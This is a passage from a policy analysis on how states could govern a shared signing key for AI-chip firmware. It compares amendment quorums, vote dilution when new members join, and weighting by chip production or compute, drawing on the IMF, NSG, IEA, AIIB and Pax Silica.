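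Aarne and Petrie face the same problem with expiring firmware, and they propose letting a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. The founders could treat the list of holders and weights the same way, requiring 70 percent to renew it unchanged and 85 percent to change it. A deadlock over changes would then leave the existing weights in place, and the chips would keep running.

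This fallback could let a few approvers agree to a strict new update and then secretly extend the old version for some of their own data centers. Similarly, A, B and D could publicly accept F's admission to the list while renewing the old list on chips that had never received the new one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips report their firmware version remotely, but note that a state could claim some chips had been lost in transit. Requiring a higher fraction for extensions would make this cheating harder, but it would also make hostage-taking easier.

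### What a chip cannot check

Aarne and Petrie consider a more ambitious safeguard, in which current rules limit what future rules may contain. If it worked, states might accept majority voting more readily, because a hostile coalition could not pass any rule it wanted. They conclude that the safeguard would be technically challenging. It is also hard to write a precise test for a principle such as "no rule may put a particular state at a disadvantage".

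A root key is a modest rule of this type, and a chip can enforce it by comparing keys and adding up numbers. But the chip cannot check what a piece of firmware will do. A, B and D could sign an ordinary update that leaves the official list unchanged but makes the chip take its operating rules from a second list containing only A and B. The start-up code would count signatures worth 70 percent and run the update. C could still veto changes to the official list, but A and B would make the operating decisions through the second one.

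The official list would still be useful even then. If D changed its mind, it could join B, C and E to sign a replacement, and the start-up code would count their signatures as before. After a resharing without C, they could not do this. So the root key cannot protect C from the coalition that has 70 percent today, but it does let C join a later coalition, provided that chip owners install what that coalition signs.

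Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be more feasible. It could work without any special test if owners were free to refuse updates, since they would install only those that gave them more options. But states could not tighten the rules when they discovered a new danger, and being able to do so is a main reason for having updates.

### Rules that survive their own use

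Besides protecting C, a separate amendment quorum may be needed for a group to settle on any rule. Barberà and Jackson study this with a model in which *n* voters have one vote each and a change passes if at least *s* of them support it. They call a rule *s* self-stable if, for every other rule, fewer than *s* voters prefer that other rule. Otherwise, *s* or more voters could use the current rule to replace it.

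A constitution in their model is a pair of numbers, (*s*, *S*). Ordinary decisions need *s* votes, and changing *s* needs *S* votes. The constitution is self-stable if no other value of *s* could get the *S* votes needed to replace the current one.

Voters disagree about the quorum *s* because some are more likely than others to support future changes, and each wants to be on the winning side. A voter's favorite quorum is the smallest number of supporters for which that voter is more likely than not to be one of them. Voters who often want change therefore prefer low quorums. This preference depends only on how likely a voter is to want change compared with the others, so if all voters have the same probability of wanting it, however small, they all favor a simple majority. In a chip arrangement, the change might be a new safety restriction. A state more worried about AI than the others would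 want a low quorum, and a state whose companies stood to lose from restrictions would want a high one.

In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five voters each support change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. The first three voters prefer a quorum of 2, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4.

| Current quorum | Who prefers another | Votes needed to change it | Result |
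|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five prefer 2 | 1 | Rises to 2 |
| 2 | Voters 4 and 5 prefer 3 | 2 | Rises to 3 |
| 3 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer 2 | 3 | Falls to 2 |
| 4 | Voters 1 to 4 prefer 3 | 4 | Falls to 3 |
| 5 | All five prefer 4 | 5 | Falls to 4 |

Without a separate amendment quorum, no quorum lasts, and the group alternates between two and three votes. Requiring four votes for amendments stops this. Ordinary decisions can then stay at three votes, because only three voters want to lower that number and only one wants to raise it, so neither change gets the four votes it needs.

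A chip arrangement with a written amendment quorum of 85 percent and no root key has, in effect, the same rule for both kinds of decision. Barberà and Jackson call such constitutions "dangerously simplistic". Many groups do have a self-stable single rule, so not every such constitution would collapse, but their result implies that founders who cannot foresee one another's preferences should not count on having such a rule.

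A higher quorum for amendments does not always make the rules stable. In another example, 11 of 16 voters are 99 percent likely to want change and the other five are 1 percent likely. The 11 would like to lower the ordinary quorum from a simple majority of nine votes to six, and they can do so under a two-thirds amendment rule, which requires only 11 votes. A simple majority for ordinary decisions with unanimity for amendments is self-stable in every group, whatever its members want.

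The model can't be used to determine whether 85 percent is the right quorum for the five founders, because it assumes a fixed group with equal votes. Barberà and Jackson leave unequal weights, like those in the IMF, to later work. They also stress that a self-stable constitution isn't necessarily a good one. Weights that no longer match anyone's chip production can last for decades if the states that benefit from them have enough votes to block a change.

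### Refusing a good change

A member may block a change it would otherwise welcome because it fears the further changes that could follow. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) analyzes groups whose current decisions determine who makes later ones. In one example, an elite that rules an absolute monarchy would prefer a constitutional one. But that would give the middle class enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least, so the elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

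C could find itself in the same position. Suppose F, a large chip producer, asks for 25 percent. C would benefit from having F's chips under the common rules. But if the founders' weights shrink in proportion, C falls from 20 percent to 15, and the other five states have exactly the 85 percent they need to amend. If all five agreed, they could then cut C's weight further or expel it. C can prevent this only by using its veto before F joins. If F took 24 percent instead, C would keep 15.2 percent and its veto, so one percentage point could decide whether C accepts.

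The founders could also guarantee C that nobody will reduce its weight again without its consent. This stricter rule for later changes can make the first change easier to pass, but only if C believes the guarantee. That again requires a check that A, B and D cannot remove by an ordinary update.

The same kind of foresight sometimes protects a weak member. Suppose A and B ask D to help them expel C and E by resharing the key. If the three remaining members keep their relative weights and the 70 percent quorum, A and B will together hold 78.6 percent and no longer need D. D would be wise to refuse, or to insist on a new threshold that A and B cannot reach alone. If D can get that threshold, it no longer has this reason to refuse, and C loses its protection.

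### Five amendment rules compared

The table applies five possible rules to the founders' illustrative weights. The first two result columns cover F's admission with an 8 percent weight, taken from all founders in proportion to their weights. The last two cover a later reweighting among the original five, in which one founder would lose 10 percentage points to another. The table assumes that a change under the fourth rule also needs the ordinary 70 percent.

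| Amendment rule | Who can block F alone | Whom the others can outvote on F | Can the others move 10 points from A to D? | Can the others move 10 points from D to A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quorum (70%) | Nobody | Any one founder | Yes, if all four agree | Yes |
| Higher quorum (85%) | A, B and C | D or E | No | Yes, if all four agree |
| Unanimity | All five | Nobody | No | No |
| Consent of every state whose weight falls | All five | Nobody | No | No |
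| 85% of both the old and the new membership | A, B and C | D or E | No | Yes, if all four agree |

Only the ordinary quorum lets the other holders reduce A's weight without its consent. It is also the rule that a plain group-key design imposes, even if the treaty specifies a different one. A would have good reason to reject it at the founding. Smaller founders might too, because it lets A, B and C pass any amendment by themselves.

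A quorum of 85 percent, which the IMF also uses for changes to its members' quotas, lets each of the three largest founders block a change alone. These founders are also the most likely to be overrepresented if production moves elsewhere. D and E can block a change only together, so a small state alone has no protection against a united group of larger ones.

Unanimity treats every founder alike, but F would also gain a veto once it joined, so each admission adds a state that can block the next. Unanimity can also be hard to replace. The draft constitution for the European Union, which Barberà and Jackson discuss, would have let national leaders move a policy area from unanimity to qualified majority voting, but only by unanimous decision. The UN Charter takes a middle course by combining a two-thirds requirement with a veto for five permanent members.

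Requiring consent from every state whose weight falls may amount to requiring unanimity for an admission, because proportional dilution lowers every existing member's percentage. If A alone gave up the 8 percent, only A would have a special right to refuse, and the other founders would have just their ordinary votes. The drafters would also have to specify whether the rule protects a state's percentage or its number of votes. If it protected only the number, A could keep its 30 votes while the total rose from 100 to 125, and its share would drop to 24 percent without its consent.

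A technical advantage of this rule about future rules is that a programmer can state it exactly. A chip could enforce it by comparing each founder's number on the old list with its number on the new one and requiring a signature wherever the number had gone down. The rule does require a key list and permanent start-up code.

Requiring approval from both the old and new memberships adds little for the founders in the table, but it gives F some influence over the terms of its own admission, because F could block them together with D or E. In a reweighting, the vote under the new weights can also strengthen a state that is already gaining. If the founders offered D a rise from 15 to 20 percent, D could not block the offer under the old weights, but it could under the new ones, so it could refuse to sign until they offered more.

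## What does letting in a new state cost the existing members?

A large chip producer would probably ask for more than the 8 percent assumed for F so far. Suppose F joins with 20 percent, and a seventh state, G, joins years later with 10 percent. These weights are illustrative, like the founders'. Every existing member gives up a fifth of its weight when F joins and a tenth when G does.

| Holder | At the founding (%) | After F joins (%) | After G joins (%) |
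|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 21.6 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 14.4 |
| D | 15 | 12 | 10.8 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 7.2 |
| F | – | 20 | 18 |
| G | – | – | 10 |
| Can block an amendment alone (quorum 85) | A, B, C | A, B, C, F | A, B, F |

C can veto amendments as long as it holds more than 15 percent of the vote. It still has 16 percent after F joins, but falls to 14.4 percent when G joins. The other six states then hold 85.6 percent and can pass amendments without C.

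C loses more power over amendments than its 1.6-point drop in voting share suggests. Once G joins, an amendment needs A, B and F plus any three of C, D, E and G, so C's 14.4 percent gives it no more influence over amendments than E's 7.2 percent gives E. C's power over ordinary updates barely changes, because it can still block one together with A, B or F.

C can thus sign for F and still refuse G, since the vote on G also needs C's signature. C could also use that signature to bargain. If G accepted less than 6.25 percent, C would stay above 15 percent. The others could also leave C at 16 percent and take G's 10 points from their own weights. A would then lose about half a point more than under equal dilution, and nobody would lose a veto.

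Or C could demand an amendment quorum above 85.6 percent. At 86 percent, C would keep its veto and no other state would gain one. The increase would have to be part of the same amendment that admits G, because the others could refuse it afterwards. Setting the quorum at 86 percent from the start would have given D, with its 15 percent, a veto at the founding. If C made the same demand at every later accession, the quorum would rise toward unanimity.

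C's answer also depends on who applies first. If G had joined first with 10 percent, C's share would have fallen to 18 percent, and F's entry with 20 percent would then have cut it to 14.4. C would have admitted G and had reason to refuse F, although F makes more chips. An applicant that waits avoids being diluted by the states that join before it (F would end with 20 percent instead of 18), but it risks being the one whose entry takes away a member's veto.

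### What a chip producer brings, and what it gets

C has to weigh this loss against the danger of leaving F outside. If F makes powerful chips without the key, companies that dislike a restriction can move their work to F's chips, and each new restriction gives them another reason to do so. Aarne and Petrie count the secret manufacture of unrestricted chips among the main ways to defeat an agreement. They think an agreement based on verification should ideally include every state that can make chips relevant to AI.

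Joining would also open F's factories to outsiders. Aarne and Petrie propose that each major bloc keep a representative at the plants that make the protected devices, and that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. They also consider deliberately spreading out the supply chain so that no state or bloc could leave the agreement and produce chips alone. No state today has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so the members have some leverage over F too.

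F would accept limits on its own chips mainly because the same limits bind its rivals. No member can rewrite the rules alone, so F's say over AI would be more durable than one promised by a stronger state. Access to advanced chips is another motive. The United States already controls their export, and Aarne and Petrie think hardware guarantees could make such oversight more multilateral and less intrusive. A state now subject to another country's export rules might prefer common rules it can vote on.

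### When joining beats racing

Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of this choice. Two major states or blocs either cooperate or race to build the most powerful AI. Cooperation is worth 1 to each of them, and winning the race is worth *U*(*W*). Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, which happens with probability *P*(doom) if they race. *P*(*W* | *D*) is a state's chance of winning the race if it is the first to defect, meaning that it secretly breaks the agreement. It has no reason to defect if

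*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*) < 1.

The decision to join is modeled as another round of the same game, except that one side may start ahead and so be more likely to win. With example values of 1.5 for winning and 10 percent for catastrophe, a state would join if its chance of winning was below about 74 percent.

Aarne and Petrie add that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. At their example values it would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is more than 1. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39. If the risk is high enough, even a state that is sure to win would do better to join. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*U*(*W*), but their inequality implies 1 − 1/*U*(*W*), which is one-third instead of two-thirds when winning is worth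 1.5.

The side that is behind can also offer concessions that make cooperation worth more than 1 to the leader. In a shared chip key, votes would be an obvious concession. A leader with an 80 percent chance would need membership to be worth more than 1.08, and the founders might have to give up some of their own voting weight to make up the difference.

The model fits F poorly. In the model, two players start an agreement together, and if either stays out there is no agreement. F would be applying to five states that already have an agreement and might well continue it without F. F may therefore be able to stay out and enjoy the safety that the founders' restraint provides, with no limits on its own chips. Under the model, weak states should be eager to join because their only alternative is racing, which at the example values gives a state with a 10 percent chance of winning only 0.135.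 If staying out were instead worth 0.9 to F, an invented figure, even a modest burden from membership could keep it from joining.

The founders can change this calculation by making something F wants, such as chips or chipmaking equipment, conditional on membership. The model also leaves out C's loss of its veto. As Aarne and Petrie say, it assumes a very equal agreement. Accession, however, is mostly a negotiation over how unequal the terms will be.

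### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules for nuclear material and technology, has 48 participating governments, no treaty and no weighted votes. According to *India's Participation in the NSG*, a paper from the Indian think tank ORF, the group decides by broad consensus on everything from its export guidelines to new participants. A new participant therefore doesn't reduce anyone's voting share, but it can hold up any later decision.

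According to ORF, admitting more supplier states gives the group better control over exports, but the group decides by consensus, so it can only work if its participants share a position on proliferation. The founders would face the same trade-off in admitting F if every approver had a veto.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes factors for admission. An applicant should be able to supply the controlled items, follow the guidelines, have legally binding export controls, and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or an equivalent agreement. India has never signed the NPT. In February 2016, a few months before India applied, the Carnegie Endowment (2016) found no clear consensus on whether to admit it or under what conditions. Some governments wanted India in for national or geostrategic reasons, while others wanted to decide without pressure on their relations with India.

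Ten years later India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports that in June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership. Support from individual members does not help much under a consensus rule.

However, India already had much of what it wanted from the group. In 2008 the participating governments agreed to allow nuclear exports to India for peaceful use in civil facilities under international safeguards. The text of the agreement, *India NSG Exemption* (2008), refers to commitments India had made. The members thus got these commitments and could trade with India without giving it a seat, and with it a veto.

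The founders of a chip key could offer F similar terms, giving it access to their chips if it puts the mechanism on its own chips. C would lose nothing. But F would have to trust rules that other states could change without it, and a state with its own chip factories can refuse more easily than one that mainly needs to import chips.

### India and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 to coordinate oil-importing countries in a supply crisis, weights its votes. Its founding treaty, published with current amendments on Latvia's official legal database, Likumi.lv, gives each country three general votes and divides another 100 by oil consumption. The treaty's table lists 30 countries with 190 votes in total, of which the United States has 45, or 23.7 percent. If a country that uses little oil joined with three votes, the American share would fall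 only to 23.3 percent.

A majority can admit a new member with 60 percent of all the weighted votes and half of the general votes cast, so the United States could not block an admission alone. But the countries present and voting must agree unanimously on how to change the weights after an accession. A member that voted against admitting an applicant and lost could still block a decision on how many votes the applicant gets. This hardly matters if the applicant consumes little oil. India, one of the world's largest consumers, would have a claim to many votes, and other members would have to give some up if the consumption votes still added up to 100.

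India cannot yet accede to the treaty because it is not a member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It would have to join the OECD first, or the IEA's members would have to amend the treaty, which again takes unanimity. India became an association country, a partner without full membership, in 2017 and later asked for full membership. In February 2024 the ministers of the member countries agreed to start discussions.

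Two years later the ministers had little to announce about India. The official summary of their February 2026 meeting welcomes "recent developments in India's membership discussions". At that meeting they unanimously invited Colombia, an OECD member that had completed the accession process, to become the 33rd member. They also agreed to start the process for Brazil, which had applied in September 2025 and was not an OECD member either, though it was negotiating to become one. Brazil will have to meet the agency's requirements for oil stocks, emergency measures and data reporting. In July, Sputnik's *尼日利亚成为国际能源署准成员国* (2026), a Russian state news report that cites the agency's website, listed six countries seeking to join, not including India.

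Requiring applicants to already belong to another body spares the members an argument over each applicant's character, because that body has already had it. The drafters of a chip key might choose such a condition for the same reason. But if the condition is based on the founders' political circle rather than the problem they want to solve, it can exclude the states whose participation matters most. India is one such state for oil security, and any major chip producer outside the founders' alliances would be one for AI chips.

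The IEA has grown around its own rule by adding association countries, which have no vote. It had 14 of them by July 2026, with Nigeria the latest. The IEA says that its members and partners together account for more than 80 percent of global energy use, up from less than 40 percent ten years earlier. Partners account for much of this growth, and they don't dilute the members' voting shares. They also don't take on a full member's obligations. A chip key could not offer associates the same exemption, because an associate whose chips ignored the common rules would be no better than an outsider.

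### Setting votes aside in advance

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender in which China is the largest shareholder, prepared for new members from the start. Its 2015 Articles of Agreement allot 981,514 of its million capital shares to the prospective founders and leave 18,486, just under 2 percent, unallocated. The bank has since grown from 57 prospective founders to more than 100 members. Applicants must already belong to the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, but this excludes few states because those two have far more members than the OECD.

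For F and G the reserve would have to be much bigger, since they end up with 28 percent between them. The founders could create 100 votes, divide 72 among themselves and keep 18 for F and 10 for G. They would have to leave the unissued votes out of the total when counting a quorum. Otherwise the five founders, with 72 votes, could never reach the 85 percent needed to admit anyone.

Counted this way, C's share still falls from 20 percent to 16 and then to 14.4, so the reserve does not reduce the dilution. The reserve does let C see the whole decline before it signs the founding treaty, when every other founder still needs C's signature. The treaty could then provide for the amendment quorum to rise from 85 to 86 percent on the day G receives its votes, which would preserve C's veto without giving D one in the meantime.

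### Pax Silica, a chip coalition without a key

States that want to cooperate on AI chips can already turn to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains. Its first signatories, in December 2025, were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026), an article in an Irish left-wing publication. By late June 2026, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026), it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI.

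Later members seem to have joined on light terms. India joined by signing the San Francisco Declaration, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told IANS that the arrangement "remains very flexible" and that members can help shape its priorities. He pointed to practical projects, including $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, covers the same announcements, made by American officials at the US Institute of Peace.

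Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in about six months, while India has waited ten years to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Much of that speed is probably because Pax Silica holds no shared key. Signing its declaration gives a country no control over what anyone's chips will run, so existing members lose no veto when another country signs.

That would change if the members decided to build a key together. As an illustration, suppose each had one equal vote and the quorums were again 70 percent for an ordinary update and 85 percent for an amendment. Among the original seven, any two could have blocked an amendment and any three an ordinary update. In a group of 24, an amendment would take 21 votes and an ordinary update 17. The original seven, even voting together, could no longer block an ordinary update, because the other 17 could pass it without them. They would surely ask for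 unequal weights before agreeing to this, and the group would then have to decide how many votes the newer members' flexible partnership was worth.

A key held only by Pax Silica's members would have a bigger defect, because it could bind their own chips but would leave the rival bloc free of the rules. Free Press Journal presents Pax Silica as a response to technological competition with China, and Aarne and Petrie model a race between two blocs.

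### A small group first, or everyone at once?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that multilateral groups should start small. States differ in how much cooperation they want, and if all of them negotiate at the outset, the reluctant ones lower the common standard. If the keenest states begin alone and admit others one by one as they come to want similar things, the group can reach the same size with a higher standard.

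Admitting reluctant states later has one advantage for a chip key. The least worried approver sets the level of caution, so each reluctant founder would weaken the rules from the first day. If state F joins later, the strict rules are already in place, and F cannot repeal them by itself with 20 percent of the votes.

F could still make new rules harder to pass, because it could block an update together with any one of A, B, C or D. The dangers change from year to year, so protecting the founding year's rules may not be worth much. Starting small would work better if the founders could finish most of their rulemaking before F joined, which seems unlikely with AI.

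In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) showed that a large membership conflicts with a demanding standard only if all members must adopt the same policy. If each can commit to a different level, the reluctant states need not hold the others back. Many treaties allow this, but a chip key with one set of rules for all chips does not, so the trade-off applies to it in full. The founders could soften the trade-off by letting chips in different countries run under different rules, but they would lose some of the reassurance they wanted from a common rule, since a rival's chips might be under looser rules.

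The larger difficulty is that the most willing states may not be the ones that make the chips. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposed an international agreement centered on a coalition led by the United States and China. It chose those two for their power, regardless of how willing they were. If a small group of willing states included no major chip producer, its strict rules would cover few chips.

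The dilution example adds a reason to bring the producers in early. If F and G were founders, C would start with 14.4 percent, or would bargain for more while voting shares were still being negotiated. It would have no veto to lose later and so no reason to keep G out. But a founding group that included every state able to make advanced chips on its own, or to stop others from making them, would be harder to assemble and would probably begin with weaker rules. Leaving out states that only use chips, however, leaves no rival source of supply outside the group. The founders can offer these states access first and votes later, with little risk to anyone except the states that have to wait.

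## What should the weights measure as chip production and compute move?

The five founders could bargain over every percentage point, or they could agree on something to count and set the weights from it. With a count, they would know when the old weights were outdated, and F and G would have some idea of what to expect. But the states that make AI chips are mostly not the states that run them, so what the founders choose to count largely determines who gets the votes.

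The weights could measure a state's role in chip production, because a state that makes chips, or an input chipmakers cannot do without, can undermine the arrangement by leaving it. They could instead measure how many chips a state runs, because states that run many have the most to lose from a bad rule. The founders could also combine several measures, as the IMF does in its quota formula.

### Where the compute is, and who owns it

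Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, an October 2026 overview by the research group Epoch AI, and rely on customs records.

The largest sites differ even more. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites in China that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

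Counting compute by location gives weight to the state that hosts a data center, even if foreigners own everything inside, while counting by ownership gives it to the owner's home state. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The United States leads under either rule. The choice matters more to smaller hosts, which could have a significant share by location and almost none by ownership.

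The same problem runs through the whole industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country takes part in. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine, but only one is carried out in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are carried out in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity.

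Location seems the better basis for a chip key because the host country can send inspectors, cut off the power or seize the chips. Counting chips by user would come closest to measuring who benefits from the compute, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Rented chips can change users within a day, and the user may be in another country.

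### Who makes the chips

Weighting votes by chip fabrication would give Taiwan the most votes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by a single Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. That foundry, TSMC, had 72 percent of the foundry market by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Global Foundry Market Hits Record $47.95 bn in Q1 2026*.

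Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity is falling. The market researcher TrendForce put it at 68 percent in 2023 and expected it to fall to 60 percent by 2027, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*. TrendForce defines advanced processes as 16/14 nanometers or finer. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce expects Taiwan's share to be about 55 percent in 2030. TrendForce attributes faster growth in the United States to TSMC's plants in Arizona and to spending by Samsung and Intel, and growth in Japan to TSMC's plant in Kumamoto and the Japanese company Rapidus. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* includes a projection that the American share of capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers will rise from zero in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032.

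Much of this movement is a Taiwanese company, TSMC, building plants abroad. It was still expanding its commitments in Arizona in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US*. Here again, the plants would add to America's weight if the founders count by location, or to Taiwan's if they count by headquarters.

If the founders counted all foundry capacity instead of only the advanced part, voting shares would shift toward China. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) describes mainland China as steadily gaining share while Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States lose it. But estimates of each country's share vary a good deal. TrendForce gave China 26 percent of foundry capacity and South Korea 12 percent in 2023. Yole's figures for 2024, as reported by SemiWiki, are 21 and 19 percent. The two firms probably count different plants, since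 capacity does not shift that much in a year. In a group where one percentage point can create a veto, the treaty would have to specify which firm's figures to use as well as what to measure.

Taiwan's legal position is a harder problem. Most governments do not recognize it as a state, and China, which claims it, would probably refuse to sign a treaty that listed Taiwan as a holder. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a separate customs territory, which need not be a state. The founders could do the same, but Beijing would find this much harder to accept if membership gave Taiwan a say over what Chinese chips compute. The founders could leave Taiwan's factories out of the count, which on TrendForce's 2023 figure would more than triple every other producer's share of advanced capacity. They could also credit each chip to the home state of the company that designed it.

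That last option would give most of Taiwan's votes to the United States. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

### Memory, machines and raw materials

Weights based on other steps in chipmaking would favor other states. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip's processor, comes mainly from South Korea. Precise figures are hard to find, but *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous and undated web page, lists two Korean companies, SK Hynix with about 57 to 62 percent of the market and Samsung with about 22 percent, or roughly four-fifths together.

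The Netherlands makes no advanced AI chips, but its company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025, according to Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*, a machine-generated summary that cites the company's annual report. Weighting production votes by sales of these machines would give the Netherlands all of the votes. That would be defensible, because a state that can stop others from building factories has more influence over future production than many states with factories of their own.

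If the formula counts equipment, however, it is hard to decide which other inputs to exclude. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and a "G7+" group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Each state would have an argument for adding the inputs that favor it. It would be simpler to count only finished AI chips and the places they run, and to let suppliers of equipment and materials bargain for votes separately.

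### Chips of unequal quality

Even finished chips are hard to add up, because some are much faster than others. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. If these were the only two producers, Huawei would have 20 percent of the chips. Huawei's chips are much slower, though, and analysts usually adjust for speed by counting in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. By this measure, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which leaves Huawei with less than 4 percent. In a formula that gave production half the weight, counting chips instead of H100-equivalents would raise China's share by about eight percentage points.

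H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated compute and ignore its memory, its connections to other chips, and its software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes its chips' real performance lower than their rating. But some tasks depend mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, and for these the newest Huawei chip may offer as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's B300. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference, the running of finished models, that includes memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A state whose chips scored well on one index and badly on the other would have a reasonable technical case for using the index that favored it.

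A chip's origin can be as debatable as its speed. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its compute output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Yet SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that the Chinese foundry SMIC will expand its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. China's weight could therefore rise if the measure counted wafers but fall over the same years if it counted finished compute.

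### Averaging production and compute

Suppose the founders give production and compute equal importance, so each state's weight is the average of its share of the group's chip production and its share of the group's compute. In the illustrative example below, A runs half of the group's compute but makes few chips, somewhat like the United States, and B makes almost half of the chips but runs few, somewhat like Taiwan.

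| Founder | Production at founding (%) | Compute at founding (%) | Weight at founding (%) | Production after five years (%) | Compute after five years (%) | Weight after five years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 45 | 32.5 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| D | 25 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Over five years, A and C build factories. B's share of production falls from 45 to 25 percent, although B may be making more chips than ever. Its weight drops to 15 percent, and it loses its veto over amendments because the other four now hold exactly the 85 percent needed to pass one. C gains ten points. A loses some of its share of compute but gains more in production, and with a weight of 32.5 percent it can block every ordinary update alone, because the others have only 67.5 percent.

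The next table compares this formula with three others. The fourth distributes 80 percent of the votes according to the average and divides the remaining 20 percent equally, so each founder gets four percentage points regardless of its chips.

| Formula | Can block an update alone, at founding (quorum 70) | Can block an update alone, after five years | Can block an amendment alone, at founding (quorum 85) | Can block an amendment alone, after five years |
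|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production only | B | Nobody | B, D | A, B, C, D |
| Compute only | A | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| Average of both | Nobody | A | A, B, C | A, C |
| Average, with a fifth of the votes shared equally | Nobody | Nobody | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |

B and D gain from a production-only formula, which would start them at 45 and 25 percent. A and C gain from a compute-only formula, which would start them at 50 and 30 percent. E has 10 percent in every column of the first table, so it could be a fairly neutral judge between these formulas, though it would gain from equal votes.

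Small changes to the formula matter as much as the choice between the two measures. If production counted for 51 percent instead of 50, B would have 15.2 percent of the votes after five years and would keep its veto over amendments. D would have 15.2 percent at the founding and would start with a veto, which it would not have under the even split. Negotiators could defend either split on principle, but they could work out beforehand which one suited them.

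The equal votes in the fourth formula help the small founders and slow the effect of industrial change. After five years, B still has 16 percent and A has exactly 30, just short of a veto over updates. But D gets a veto over amendments for the first few years. The equal votes would also have to go to holders rather than individual states, because otherwise the European Union's 27 members could join separately and collect most of them.

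Population would be another counterweight. It changes slowly, a census can measure it, and no government would increase it to gain influence over chips. Counting it would strengthen India and China most. But states with many people and few chips have little to withhold from the arrangement, so the chipmaking states would have little reason to give population more than a small weight.

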